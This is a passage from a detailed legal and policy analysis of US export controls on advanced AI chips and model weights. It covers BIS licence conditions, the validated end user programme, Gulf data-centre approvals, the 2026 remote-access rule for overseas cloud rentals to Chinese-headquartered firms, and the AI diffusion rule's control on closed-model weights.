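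BIS can attach conditions to the licence that limit the number of chips, name the permitted users, restrict the use, or require reports and inspections. The Export Control Reform Act doesn't list acceptable conditions, and it exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A US developer that wanted to train in Riyadh and disliked a condition would have few options besides negotiating or building elsewhere.

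BIS could probably attach conditions on the training itself to a licence, such as notice before a run above a certain size or security for the finished weights. BIS normally keeps licences confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever done this with a US developer. The published programmes and rules are a better guide to the conditions it has considered.

### The validated end user programme

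In October 2024 BIS created a way to supply data centres without a licence application for every shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended to data centres an existing programme for trusted buyers in China and India. An operator applies once, and if it is approved, exporters can send it chips and most other controlled equipment the data centre needs. The programme was open to data centres in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except D:5 countries.

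The operator has to give the government a great deal of information in return:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law prevents it from naming them;
- its business ties with organisations on US restricted-party lists;
- physical security and cybersecurity measures, including who can get into the building and who can log in;
- how it checks its own staff, its suppliers and, if it is a cloud provider, its customers' access;
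- a technology control plan setting out how much computing power each end use needs;
- its network design, and its training and procedures for complying with export controls.

A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decides. The operator must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who check for missing chips and misuse of computing power. Its government must also give the US assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, so the operator can't qualify through good security alone.

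Approval comes as a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions. BIS's example conditions include keeping out people who work for organisations or countries of concern, and not supplying such customers with computing power above a set threshold. The operator can move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needs separate authorisation to send them to a third party abroad.

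Every six months, the operator reports on its stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how it is using its computing power, and who its customers are. These reports are about as close as the programme gets to monitoring training. If a US developer took over half of an approved data centre for three months, BIS could learn the developer's name and roughly what the chips were doing. But the rule doesn't require the operator to report a model's size, its abilities or any safety test, and a cloud operator often wouldn't know them.

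The programme lasted only about three months in that form. In January 2025 BIS's AI diffusion rule split it into universal authorisations for companies building around the world and national ones for specific locations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the diffusion rule. It is unclear whether that fully restored the programme's 2024 version, and an operator could not safely assume it did.

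The programme doesn't seem to have been used much either. BIS publishes the names of validated end users in a supplement to the EAR, but it announced no data centre approvals before the January 2025 changes. The best-known approvals since then, in the Gulf, were licences.

### The Gulf approvals

Microsoft said on 3 November 2025 that it had received licences in September to ship chips to the UAE with the combined computing power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s. The actual number of chips would be far smaller, because Microsoft planned to use the much newer GB300. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the total TPP is about 300 million, equal to roughly 19,000 H200s. Microsoft had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under licences from the Biden administration.

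On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced approvals for two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain, an AI company that the Saudi state set up that year, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H200, so either approval would cover more computing power than the 50,000-chip Abu Dhabi cluster in the earlier example. On the same day, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, where xAI, a US developer, might train models.

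Commerce said both approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. It didn't say in the announcement what the companies had to report, and it didn't mention training runs, model evaluations or weights. Microsoft also described its conditions in terms of security. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 had given the US and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use of AI, but an assurance about responsible use is much weaker than a duty to let officials test a model. The licences may contain more specific terms.

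Licence terms have mattered less in the UAE since July 2026, when BIS exempted the companies named in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*. Any conditions in G42's 2025 licence presumably still apply to the chips it bought under that licence, but no licence covers the chips it receives under the exemption. BIS can still threaten to take a company off the list, or to let G42's approval lapse in April 2027. This gives BIS a lot of leverage while G42 wants more chips, but less once G42 has enough.

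Humain has no such exemption, so BIS can set new conditions whenever Humain or a US cloud company wants to bring in more chips than its licence allows. BIS would therefore currently find it easier to influence how developers train large models in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE.

### Conditions written into a rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China is unusual because its conditions are public. It limits total processing performance (TPP) to 21,000 and total memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, and Nvidia's H200 is well under them. BIS reviews licence applications for these chips case by case only if the applicant makes nine certifications.

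Several of these requirements protect American buyers. The applicant must show that the sale won't delay any US orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. The total computing power of a chip model sold to China and Macau can't exceed half the total sold for use in the United States since that model went on sale. If US customers had bought 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy 300,000, six times the number in the Abu Dhabi example. The limit stops rising as American buyers move on to newer chips.

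An independent laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment, though it can do so by sampling. The lab must have its headquarters in the US, be free of Chinese control and have no stake in the sale. BIS can revoke the lab's status at any time, for any reason. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the US before they go to China to qualify.

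The remaining certifications concern the buyer. The chips must not be for military or intelligence use, and the buyer must screen its customers and describe its physical security. The applicant has to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent company is in one of them.

If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that this provider won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. The provider also may not give prohibited military or intelligence users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

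This is the clearest published example of BIS using a chip licence to control a trained model. The model doesn't have to be subject to the EAR, because the applicant accepts the restriction as a condition of getting the chips. BIS could put a similar term in a licence for a data centre in Saudi Arabia, including one for an American developer.

The restriction could also keep Chinese cloud companies from publishing the weights of models trained on licensed H200s, which BIS may not have intended. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. On a literal reading, a cloud company that did this would be passing the weights to thousands of undisclosed users. The certification would not cover a developer that bought its own chips and rented none of them out, so that developer could publish its model freely.

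The certifications would be difficult to enforce. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of them by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but someone in Shenzhen can copy model weights without an American official noticing. The applicant, usually the chip seller or a distributor, has the most to lose from a false certification but has limited ability to see what its customer does later. None of the nine certifications limits the size of a training run or requires anyone to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities.

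The new policy applies to China and Macau and leaves the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese developer that wants H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen can therefore get case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Johor should expect a refusal for the same chips. This difference is hard to justify on monitoring grounds, because US officials could probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China. The policy also gives the subsidiary a good reason to rent chips that someone else has bought.

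## Does renting computing power to a foreign developer count as an export?

Renting out computing power is not an export in itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position in 2009 and has since narrowed it but not dropped it. But since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a licence for its advanced chips if it uses them to supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The licence is for the chips, so the Chinese customer doesn't apply for anything. An American developer renting in the same building doesn't trigger the rule.

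### The cloud opinions

BIS (2009) concluded that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It did so in an advisory opinion, an official letter on how the regulations apply to a particular set of facts, in reply to a letter about companies that let customers store data or run programs on their computers. The EAR cover items, meaning goods, software and technology, and a company that lets a customer use its machines over a network doesn't ship any of those. If the customer creates something controlled on the machines and downloads it in another country, the customer is the exporter.

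BIS later issued two more opinions, and *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes all three. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider doesn't need export licences for its foreign IT staff just because they can see customers' controlled data. In November 2014 it found that letting customers use software online without downloading it isn't an export either. The lawyer DeButts (2014) noted at the time that this holds only if the provider doesn't itself export controlled software or technology along with the service.

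The opinions were also limited to specific facts, and they dealt more with providers' duties than with customers'. The 2009 letter was about customers storing data and running "pre-determined programs", and BIS is unlikely to have had in mind ten thousand AI accelerators working on one model for three months. But the reasoning didn't depend on how powerful the computers were.

The question became important in October 2022, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but not from renting them. A year later, BIS partly addressed this by requiring a licence for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in a country where chip exports otherwise need no licence. A Norwegian provider, however, could buy the chips freely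 and rent them to a Chinese developer.

BIS could restrict remote use of chips by attaching conditions to an export licence, as in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. Data centres that needed no licence did not face such conditions.

The opinions mostly favour a US developer training abroad, because the operator in Abu Dhabi isn't exporting anything by renting out its chips. The developer still exports its training code, but under a 2016 amendment to the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or source code is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. An export happens only when the developer gives someone abroad the means of access, such as a password or a decryption key. It is less clear whether this exemption also covers training, because the chips normally have to work on decrypted data. The uncertainty may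 not matter much in practice, since most training code needs no licence for the UAE.

### The May 2025 policy statement

Alongside its May 2025 guidance on Huawei's chips, BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement explained when BIS thought the existing end-use controls in Part 744 of the EAR might apply to a cloud provider, but it created no new licence requirement. These controls require a licence, whatever the destination, if an exporter knows that an item will help to make weapons of mass destruction or will go to certain military-intelligence users.

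BIS described three situations, all involving training for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In the first, a company sells chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training. In the second, a cloud provider that already has the chips transfers them within the country to someone who will use them that way. In the third, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a US person provides support, or performs "any contract, service, or employment", that may assist the training.

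The Chinese headquarters weren't enough to require a licence. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the exporter also had to know, from public information or from what the customer said, that the work was connected to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That is difficult to establish for a general-purpose model. A provider renting to a Chinese online shop would have little reason to suspect such a connection, but it would find it much harder to claim ignorance if the customer had announced a contract with the People's Liberation Army.

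The statement probably changed providers' worries more than it changed what the law prohibited. A provider that had read it couldn't easily claim later to have been unaware of the risk. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) collected the views of several law firms. Akin advised companies to check whether the "catch-all" controls covered their business, especially if Chinese-headquartered companies were involved. Gibson Dunn thought BIS now expected more checking by cloud providers and the companies that sell them chips. Akin also suggested that the administration might be seeking leverage in negotiations over other countries' access to chips.

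Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS might also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting contrary to the policies in the statement, even if the company had not violated the EAR. BIS can do this because its test for listing is whether a company's activities are contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. For a Malaysian cloud company that buys everything from Nvidia, being listed would be worse than most fines.

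### Americans who help with the training

BIS's warning about US persons relies on section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts their "support" for weapons of mass destruction and for military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China. Support can mean work that the person knows may help one of those users, even if it involves no item subject to the EAR. The section defines US persons as citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees; entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches; and anyone in the United States.

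An American engineer at a Singaporean cloud company could therefore need a licence to keep a cluster running for a Chinese customer, even if none of the chips came under US law. But the definition of a military-intelligence user is narrow, covering the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, so an ordinary Chinese AI lab would not normally count. For the rule to apply, the engineer would have to know that the model was for one of those organisations or would help one.

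BIS has gone further in chipmaking. Under section 744.6 it can notify people that an activity needs a licence because it could involve prohibited support. In October 2022 it used this power to require US persons to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain plants in China. Under this rule BIS does not have to prove a military connection each time. Within a week ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

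BIS could try the same approach with Americans who train large models for Chinese companies, but it has not done so. Using it against an American lab training its own commercial model in Abu Dhabi would be a stretch, because BIS would have to argue that training a chatbot for the general public could involve support for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. It has never made that argument about chatbots from American companies.

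### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would answer the question more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities the President can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would let BIS require licences for remote access. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced another in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

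The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network, from a different location than the item. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The access can be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Negligence is a much lower standard than the "knowledge" that the EAR usually require, so a cloud company could be liable for failing to check who its customer was.

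The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules under it. Those rules could be very broad, because "foreign person" includes British and French labs as well as Chinese ones. They could also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, which involves no export. The bill would not cover an American lab whose engineers are all American, because no foreign person would be using the chips remotely. It might cover an American lab with some foreign engineers, depending on the rules BIS wrote.

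Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, its definition includes remote access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations, or conduct surveillance that would undermine human rights. These capabilities are closer to what people worry about in frontier AI than a chip count is, but a rule based on them would be awkward to administer, because BIS would have to decide whether a model was dangerous before anyone had trained it.

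The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee and was still there in March 2026. When ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on the new BIS rule in mid-November, the bill had passed only the House. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless the Senate passes it or adds its text to another bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### How section 744.24 works

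BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR through the remote access rule, without waiting for Congress. The section is an end-use control, so the licence requirement depends on how the chips will be used, not on the country they are going to.

Suppose a Norwegian company orders 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips from a server maker in Taiwan and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Until November 2026 the server maker could ship the order without a licence, because shipments to Norway have no destination-based licence requirement and the buyer isn't Chinese. Now it needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of shipping, that the chips will go into a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The thousand chips have a total TPP of about 15.8 million, above the 12 million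 that counts as "significant", so a server maker with that knowledge needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as applying to items that will be used in such a data centre, which seems to mean all 5,000 chips and not only the Chinese developer's 1,000. The rule has no exception for other customers, so if an American developer had reserved the other 4,000 for a training run, its chips could be held up because the Chinese developer was using the same data centre.

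The control covers 3A090 chips, 4A090 servers, the related ".z" items, and the associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

#### Who counts as the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company with the relevant headquarters. The control can therefore still apply if the Norwegian company rents to a Singaporean reseller that rents to the Chinese developer. It can probably also apply if an American consultancy rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, since the computing would be "for" the carmaker. In that case, US law would affect an American company's training run abroad because of where its client is headquartered.

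The answer is less clear when a data centre runs a trained model and Chinese companies pay to send it questions. The companies receive answers but don't control the chips. But BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and an official could argue that the companies have indirect access to the computing power that produces the answers.

The rule is also somewhat unclear about whether to combine the chips of several customers. Its introduction refers to "an entity" in some places and "companies" in others. If the Norwegian company has ten Chinese customers with 100 chips each, a cautious lawyer would tell it to count all 1,000 chips together.

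Sellers, foundries and data centres must check their customers for Chinese ownership or control, including indirect ownership. In most of the world no law requires cloud providers to collect this information, so some will have to start identifying their customers to comply with an export rule.

#### When the use changes later

Suppose instead that the Norwegian company has only Norwegian customers when the chips arrive. The server maker can legally ship them without a licence. Two years later, the Chinese developer signs up to rent 1,000 of them. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, so the Norwegian company now needs a licence. The same applies to anyone else who has the chips by then, including a second-hand buyer with no part in the original export.

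The company might try to stay below the threshold by putting 600 of the developer's chips in Oslo and 600 in Bergen. Each group has a TPP of about 9.5 million. But BIS adds up the TPP of "linked" data centres, which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites working as one cluster would have a combined TPP of about 19 million. If the sites were not linked, the company would apparently need no licence for either.

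Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to these customers from the rest. This could be a cheap way to comply with the rule, but also a way to get around it. A Chinese developer renting 600 chips at each of ten unconnected sites would have trouble training one large model on all 6,000. It could still run many small experiments or serve a popular app, and a lot of AI work is of this kind.

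The de minimis allowance doesn't help either. The Mexican server bound for Berlin in the earlier example would no longer qualify for it if the seller knew that the data centre would rent to Chinese companies above the threshold.

#### What BIS leaves out

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, and gives online retailers and social media companies as examples. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could benefit. BIS's reason is that recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security. That seems right, but the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and the provider may not be able to tell what a customer is using them for. Chinese companies with a large social media business can explain renting thousands of chips more easily than other Chinese AI companies can.

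Otherwise BIS reviews licence applications case by case. That standard is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company's subsidiary faces if it tries to buy the chips in a third country.

Data centres that served these customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Stan (2026) reports the same deadline in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

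For 5,000 H200s in Norway, the position is now as follows, if a Chinese tenant rents at least 1,000 of them and no military or intelligence user is involved:

| Who buys the chips | Who uses them | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Itself | Licence | Licence |
| Norwegian cloud company | Chinese developer | No licence | Licence |
| US cloud company | Chinese developer | No licence | Licence |
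| Norwegian cloud company | US developer only | No licence | No licence |
| US cloud company | US developer only | No licence | No licence |

A US headquarters makes no difference under section 744.24, because the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the other four named countries doesn't extend to that section.

Data centres inside the United States seem to be treated differently, because an American company that buys chips and keeps them in Virginia makes no export, reexport or in-country transfer. A Chinese developer might therefore find it legally easier to rent 1,000 chips in Virginia than in Norway. BIS aimed the rule at overseas data centres, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover domestic ones.

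### What 12 million TPP measures

The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or fewer than 380 of its newer GB300 chips, which would fill about five racks.

To see what this is worth in training, TPP has to become operations per second, which means dividing it by the bit length, here 16:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷

Chips don't reach their peak speed for long in a real training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster manages about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. In its 2024 reporting proposal, BIS set the size of a reportable training run at 10²⁶ operations. Getting there would take:

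10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

No developer would train a frontier model with only 12 million TPP, the threshold amount. Finishing in 90 days would take around 32,500 H100s, about 43 times the threshold. So the threshold is not an estimate of the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

But a developer can do useful training on 760 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. On 760 chips, that would take about five months. DeepSeek might have lost its place in the market by training more slowly, but it could have trained the model while exceeding the threshold only slightly, or stayed under it by using a few chips fewer.

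TPP also doesn't account for time. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s for a week is above the threshold, and one that rents 700 for three years is below it, although the second does more than a hundred times as much computing. Unless the chips are running a recommender system, the count is the same whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or predicting the weather.

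BIS measured capacity for fairly good reasons. A cloud provider knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer, but it often can't see what the customer is computing and normally shouldn't look. An official visiting the data centre could also roughly check the number of chips, but would have a hard time checking the number of operations. BIS is also worried about Chinese companies running advanced models, which the size of a training run wouldn't measure. It says that computing power at this level can be used for "training or running" them.

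The rule's drawback is that it covers a lot of ordinary business. A Chinese bank or drug company that rents 800 chips in Frankfurt for work unrelated to frontier AI puts its provider above the threshold. The provider can apply for a licence and may well get it under case-by-case review, but many providers will find it simpler to turn such customers away.

For the same reason, BIS learns almost nothing about a frontier model through section 744.24. A licence application might give the customer's name and the number of chips, but it would not necessarily include the number of operations in a training run, the results of any safety tests or what happens to the finished weights, unless BIS asked for them.

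### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also commented in the rule on the legal status of existing data centres that give Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". They matter because, if some of those data centres needed a licence all along, the companies that supplied and ran them could face penalties for business they did years ago. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

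BIS can reasonably argue that some of these arrangements already needed a licence under the 2023 requirement for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre for a single Chinese customer, to the customer's design and with the customer's money, the chips seem destined for that customer, regardless of who owns the building. The 2009 opinion was about a service open to customers in general, and BIS never said that a provider could serve as a front. In May 2025 it also warned publicly that renting chips for Chinese companies' AI training might need a licence. In its press release, BIS says the new rule aims to stop companies from circumventing "existing restrictions", which fits the idea that at least some of these arrangements were evasion.

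The companies can reply that BIS itself calls section 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests it wasn't already the law. BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014 said that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR, and it didn't withdraw them when it wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. The policy statement of May 2025 required a military-intelligence or weapons connection, which would have been unnecessary if every large rental to a Chinese company had already needed a licence.

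They can also point to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the May document on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. BIS said that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data centre operators otherwise complying with the EAR didn't have to stop using the chips. The guidance concerned who owns or receives the chips, not rental. Still, a company that read it in June would not have concluded that it had to cut off its Chinese customers.

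The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), agrees with the companies that, in general, export controls before the new rule did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where the chips themselves would need a licence. American courts are also reluctant to uphold penalties if the agency hasn't given fair warning that the conduct is prohibited. For an ordinary cloud company with many customers, a few of them Chinese, the argument that it broke the law before November 2026 looks weak, even unfair. A data centre built for one Chinese company is different, and the case there may depend on contracts and emails that show who actually controlled the chips.

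The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which may be relevant. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The officials who described the earlier data centres may not have been the ones who spent fifteen years answering cloud companies' questions.

### Does the statute cover a service?

A company challenging the rule itself would probably argue that Congress gave the President power over items and over certain activities of US persons, and that a Norwegian company renting out computers falls under neither power. On this view, BIS has relabelled a service it can't regulate as a transfer of chips. The chips haven't moved, and the Norwegian company still owns them, operates them and uses them to run a data centre.

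The Remote Access Security Act supports the argument that current law doesn't cover remote access. The House voted to add remote access to the statute as a separate category, which suggests that its members thought the existing categories didn't include it. Senator McCormick said that under current law, BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remotely using advanced chips. Courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law, since members of Congress may introduce a bill to settle a doubt rather than to fill a gap. But McCormick's statement is awkward for the government because he is a sponsor from the President's own party.

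On the other side, BIS claims to license the chips, not the rental. Chips are certainly items, and BIS has always been able to refuse a licence because of what the buyer plans to do with them. A rule against selling a machine tool to a factory that makes missile parts for other companies would be a normal end-use control, even though making parts for others is a service. Congress also told Commerce to keep a list of end uses that threaten national security. The Export Control Reform Act itself, not just BIS's regulations, defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use.

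BIS's position therefore seems strong for new shipments. If the server maker knows that the chips will serve a Chinese developer, the rule is hard to distinguish from other end-use controls. The rule is more open to dispute when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. A court would have to decide whether a data centre that takes on a Chinese client has changed the "end use" of its chips or has just found another client for the same use. I think most export lawyers would say BIS has the better argument, because the statute lets the agency decide which uses matter.

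The difficult case is a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 and isn't buying more chips. Nothing is being shipped, and neither the use nor the user has changed since the rule took effect, so it is hard to identify a transfer for BIS to license. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with "future export restrictions" instead of saying that continuing the service would be a violation. BIS can carry out that threat without a new theory of the statute, because it can restrict the next shipment of chips on ordinary grounds.

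It will be hard to get a court to settle these questions, because the Act bars the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency. A company could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or raise the point in its defence if BIS tried to fine it. Since 2024 federal courts have generally had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, which would help the company. However, judges tend to be cautious when the government invokes national security.

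Few operators will want to be the test case. A Malaysian company with a large Chinese customer has until 17 February to decide whether to apply for a licence, drop the customer or do nothing. If it applies, it has to tell BIS what it has been doing, and BIS has not clearly ruled out treating some of that activity as a violation. If it does nothing, it may not be able to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips.

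## What did the AI diffusion rule control, and what did its rescission remove?

The AI diffusion rule was the only US export regulation that required a licence for a trained model itself. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. It also came closer than any other export rule to specifying where American developers could train. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

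### The control on weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the classification 4E091 for the "parameters" of advanced AI models, which it defined as any value a model learns during training. A model fell under 4E091 if its developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train it, roughly what 32,500 H100s can do in 90 days. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

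BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for how capable a model is. Developers budget computing before a large training run, so they know early whether they will exceed the threshold, but nobody knows how capable a model will be until it exists. BIS called the proxy reasonable and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The rule exempted openly published weights, however powerful the model. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now".

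Closed models were also exempt if they were less capable than the best open model, since there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one was free. The US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would work out where that line was, and a developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it. The threshold could rise but never fall below 10²⁶ operations. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ could be exported anywhere. The scope of US controls would therefore have depended partly on which models Chinese and European labs chose to publish.

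Many companies download an open model and train it further on their own data, which produces a closed model built on an open one. BIS did not control these models if the extra training stayed within the higher of two limits: 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 per cent of the operations needed to match the best open model. In the example above, the second limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵, so it would apply. Very few companies that fine-tune models would come near either figure.

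BIS required a licence to send weights covered by 4E091 to any country or to transfer them within one. It expected to approve applications for end users headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured countries and to refuse the rest. The regulation itself is narrower than the rule's introduction, which at one point describes a presumption of denial for "every license application".

Companies headquartered in a favoured country mostly didn't need to apply for a licence. A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let them receive weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries if the storage site met certain security standards. The exception depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Brazilian company needed a licence to keep an American lab's weights on its servers in London, and BIS expected to refuse such licences.

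Under the rule, a lab in California could let a permanent employee from India work with the weights without a licence. The rule also did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving the weights, so the Brazilian company could still pay to use it.

### A model trained in Riyadh

The foreign direct product rule for chips doesn't cover AI models, so BIS wrote another version for weights, paragraph (l) of section 734.9. It treated a data centre as a plant and the chips inside as its "major components". If those chips were advanced and subject to the EAR, any 4E091 weights the data centre produced were also subject to the EAR. The rule could therefore cover weights produced in Saudi Arabia on servers built in Mexico, with chips made in Taiwan using American design software.

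A developer couldn't avoid the control by fine-tuning the model on other hardware afterwards. Since BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend chips are subject to the EAR, even a model trained entirely on those chips might have been covered.

Suppose a Saudi company with no American staff or investors had trained a closed model in Riyadh with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on Nvidia chips it had bought legally. The model is better than any open one, so it falls under 4E091. Leaving aside any conditions in the chip licence, the company's options under BIS's rule would have been these:

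| What the company wants to do | Licence for the weights? |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights on its own servers in Riyadh and sell access over the internet | No |
| Copy them to its branch in London | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Give them to another Saudi company in Riyadh | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Sell a copy to a German company for use in Germany | No, if the storage site meets the security standards |
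| Send them to a server in Virginia | No, but it would need one to send them out again to London or Riyadh |
| Publish them for anyone to download | No |

The last row is odd because the company could publish its model to the whole world, including China, but could not give it to a nearby business partner. BIS reasoned that open models help researchers and small companies, as well as people who study risks and build defences. That is a fair argument about open models in general, but the rule would have made publishing the legally easiest way for this company to share its work, which BIS can't have wanted.

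A French developer that trained the same model in the same building could have sent the weights to Paris without a licence. An American developer could also have sent them to California, since the EAR don't treat bringing items into the United States as an export or a reexport. For American developers, the control on weights would mostly have been a duty to store securely any weights they kept abroad.

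Paragraph (l) mattered more, on paper, for a Chinese developer renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It covered that developer's model weights too, and sending them to Shenzhen would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. It's hard to see how BIS would have stopped the weights from leaving, but it could have taken enforcement action against the Malaysian operator if the operator had knowingly helped. BIS now has no equivalent control on the model.

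### Chips in three groups of countries

The rule also required a licence to send the more powerful class of advanced chips to any country. This class covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. BIS then created exceptions based on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

BIS put 18 countries on its favoured list: ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and the UK, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under the AIA exception, companies from these countries or the United States could buy as many chips as they liked for data centres in any of them. The buyer had to promise, once, not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. The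 seller had to send BIS the promise only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H200s.

That promise was a forerunner of the 2026 remote access rule, but the two had different scopes. The diffusion rule would have stopped a Norwegian cloud company from renting a frontier-sized cluster to an Indian or Polish developer as well as a Chinese one. It would have let the same company rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer, which now requires a licence.

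BIS kept its existing restrictions for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. It put all other countries, well over a hundred, in a middle group that included the Gulf states, India, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil and 16 of the 27 EU members (Cyprus is in D:5).

Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit:

| Route | What the limit covered | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
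|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | One corporate group, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | One whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | One approved company from the US or a favoured country | Shares of the company's own total | No fixed number |

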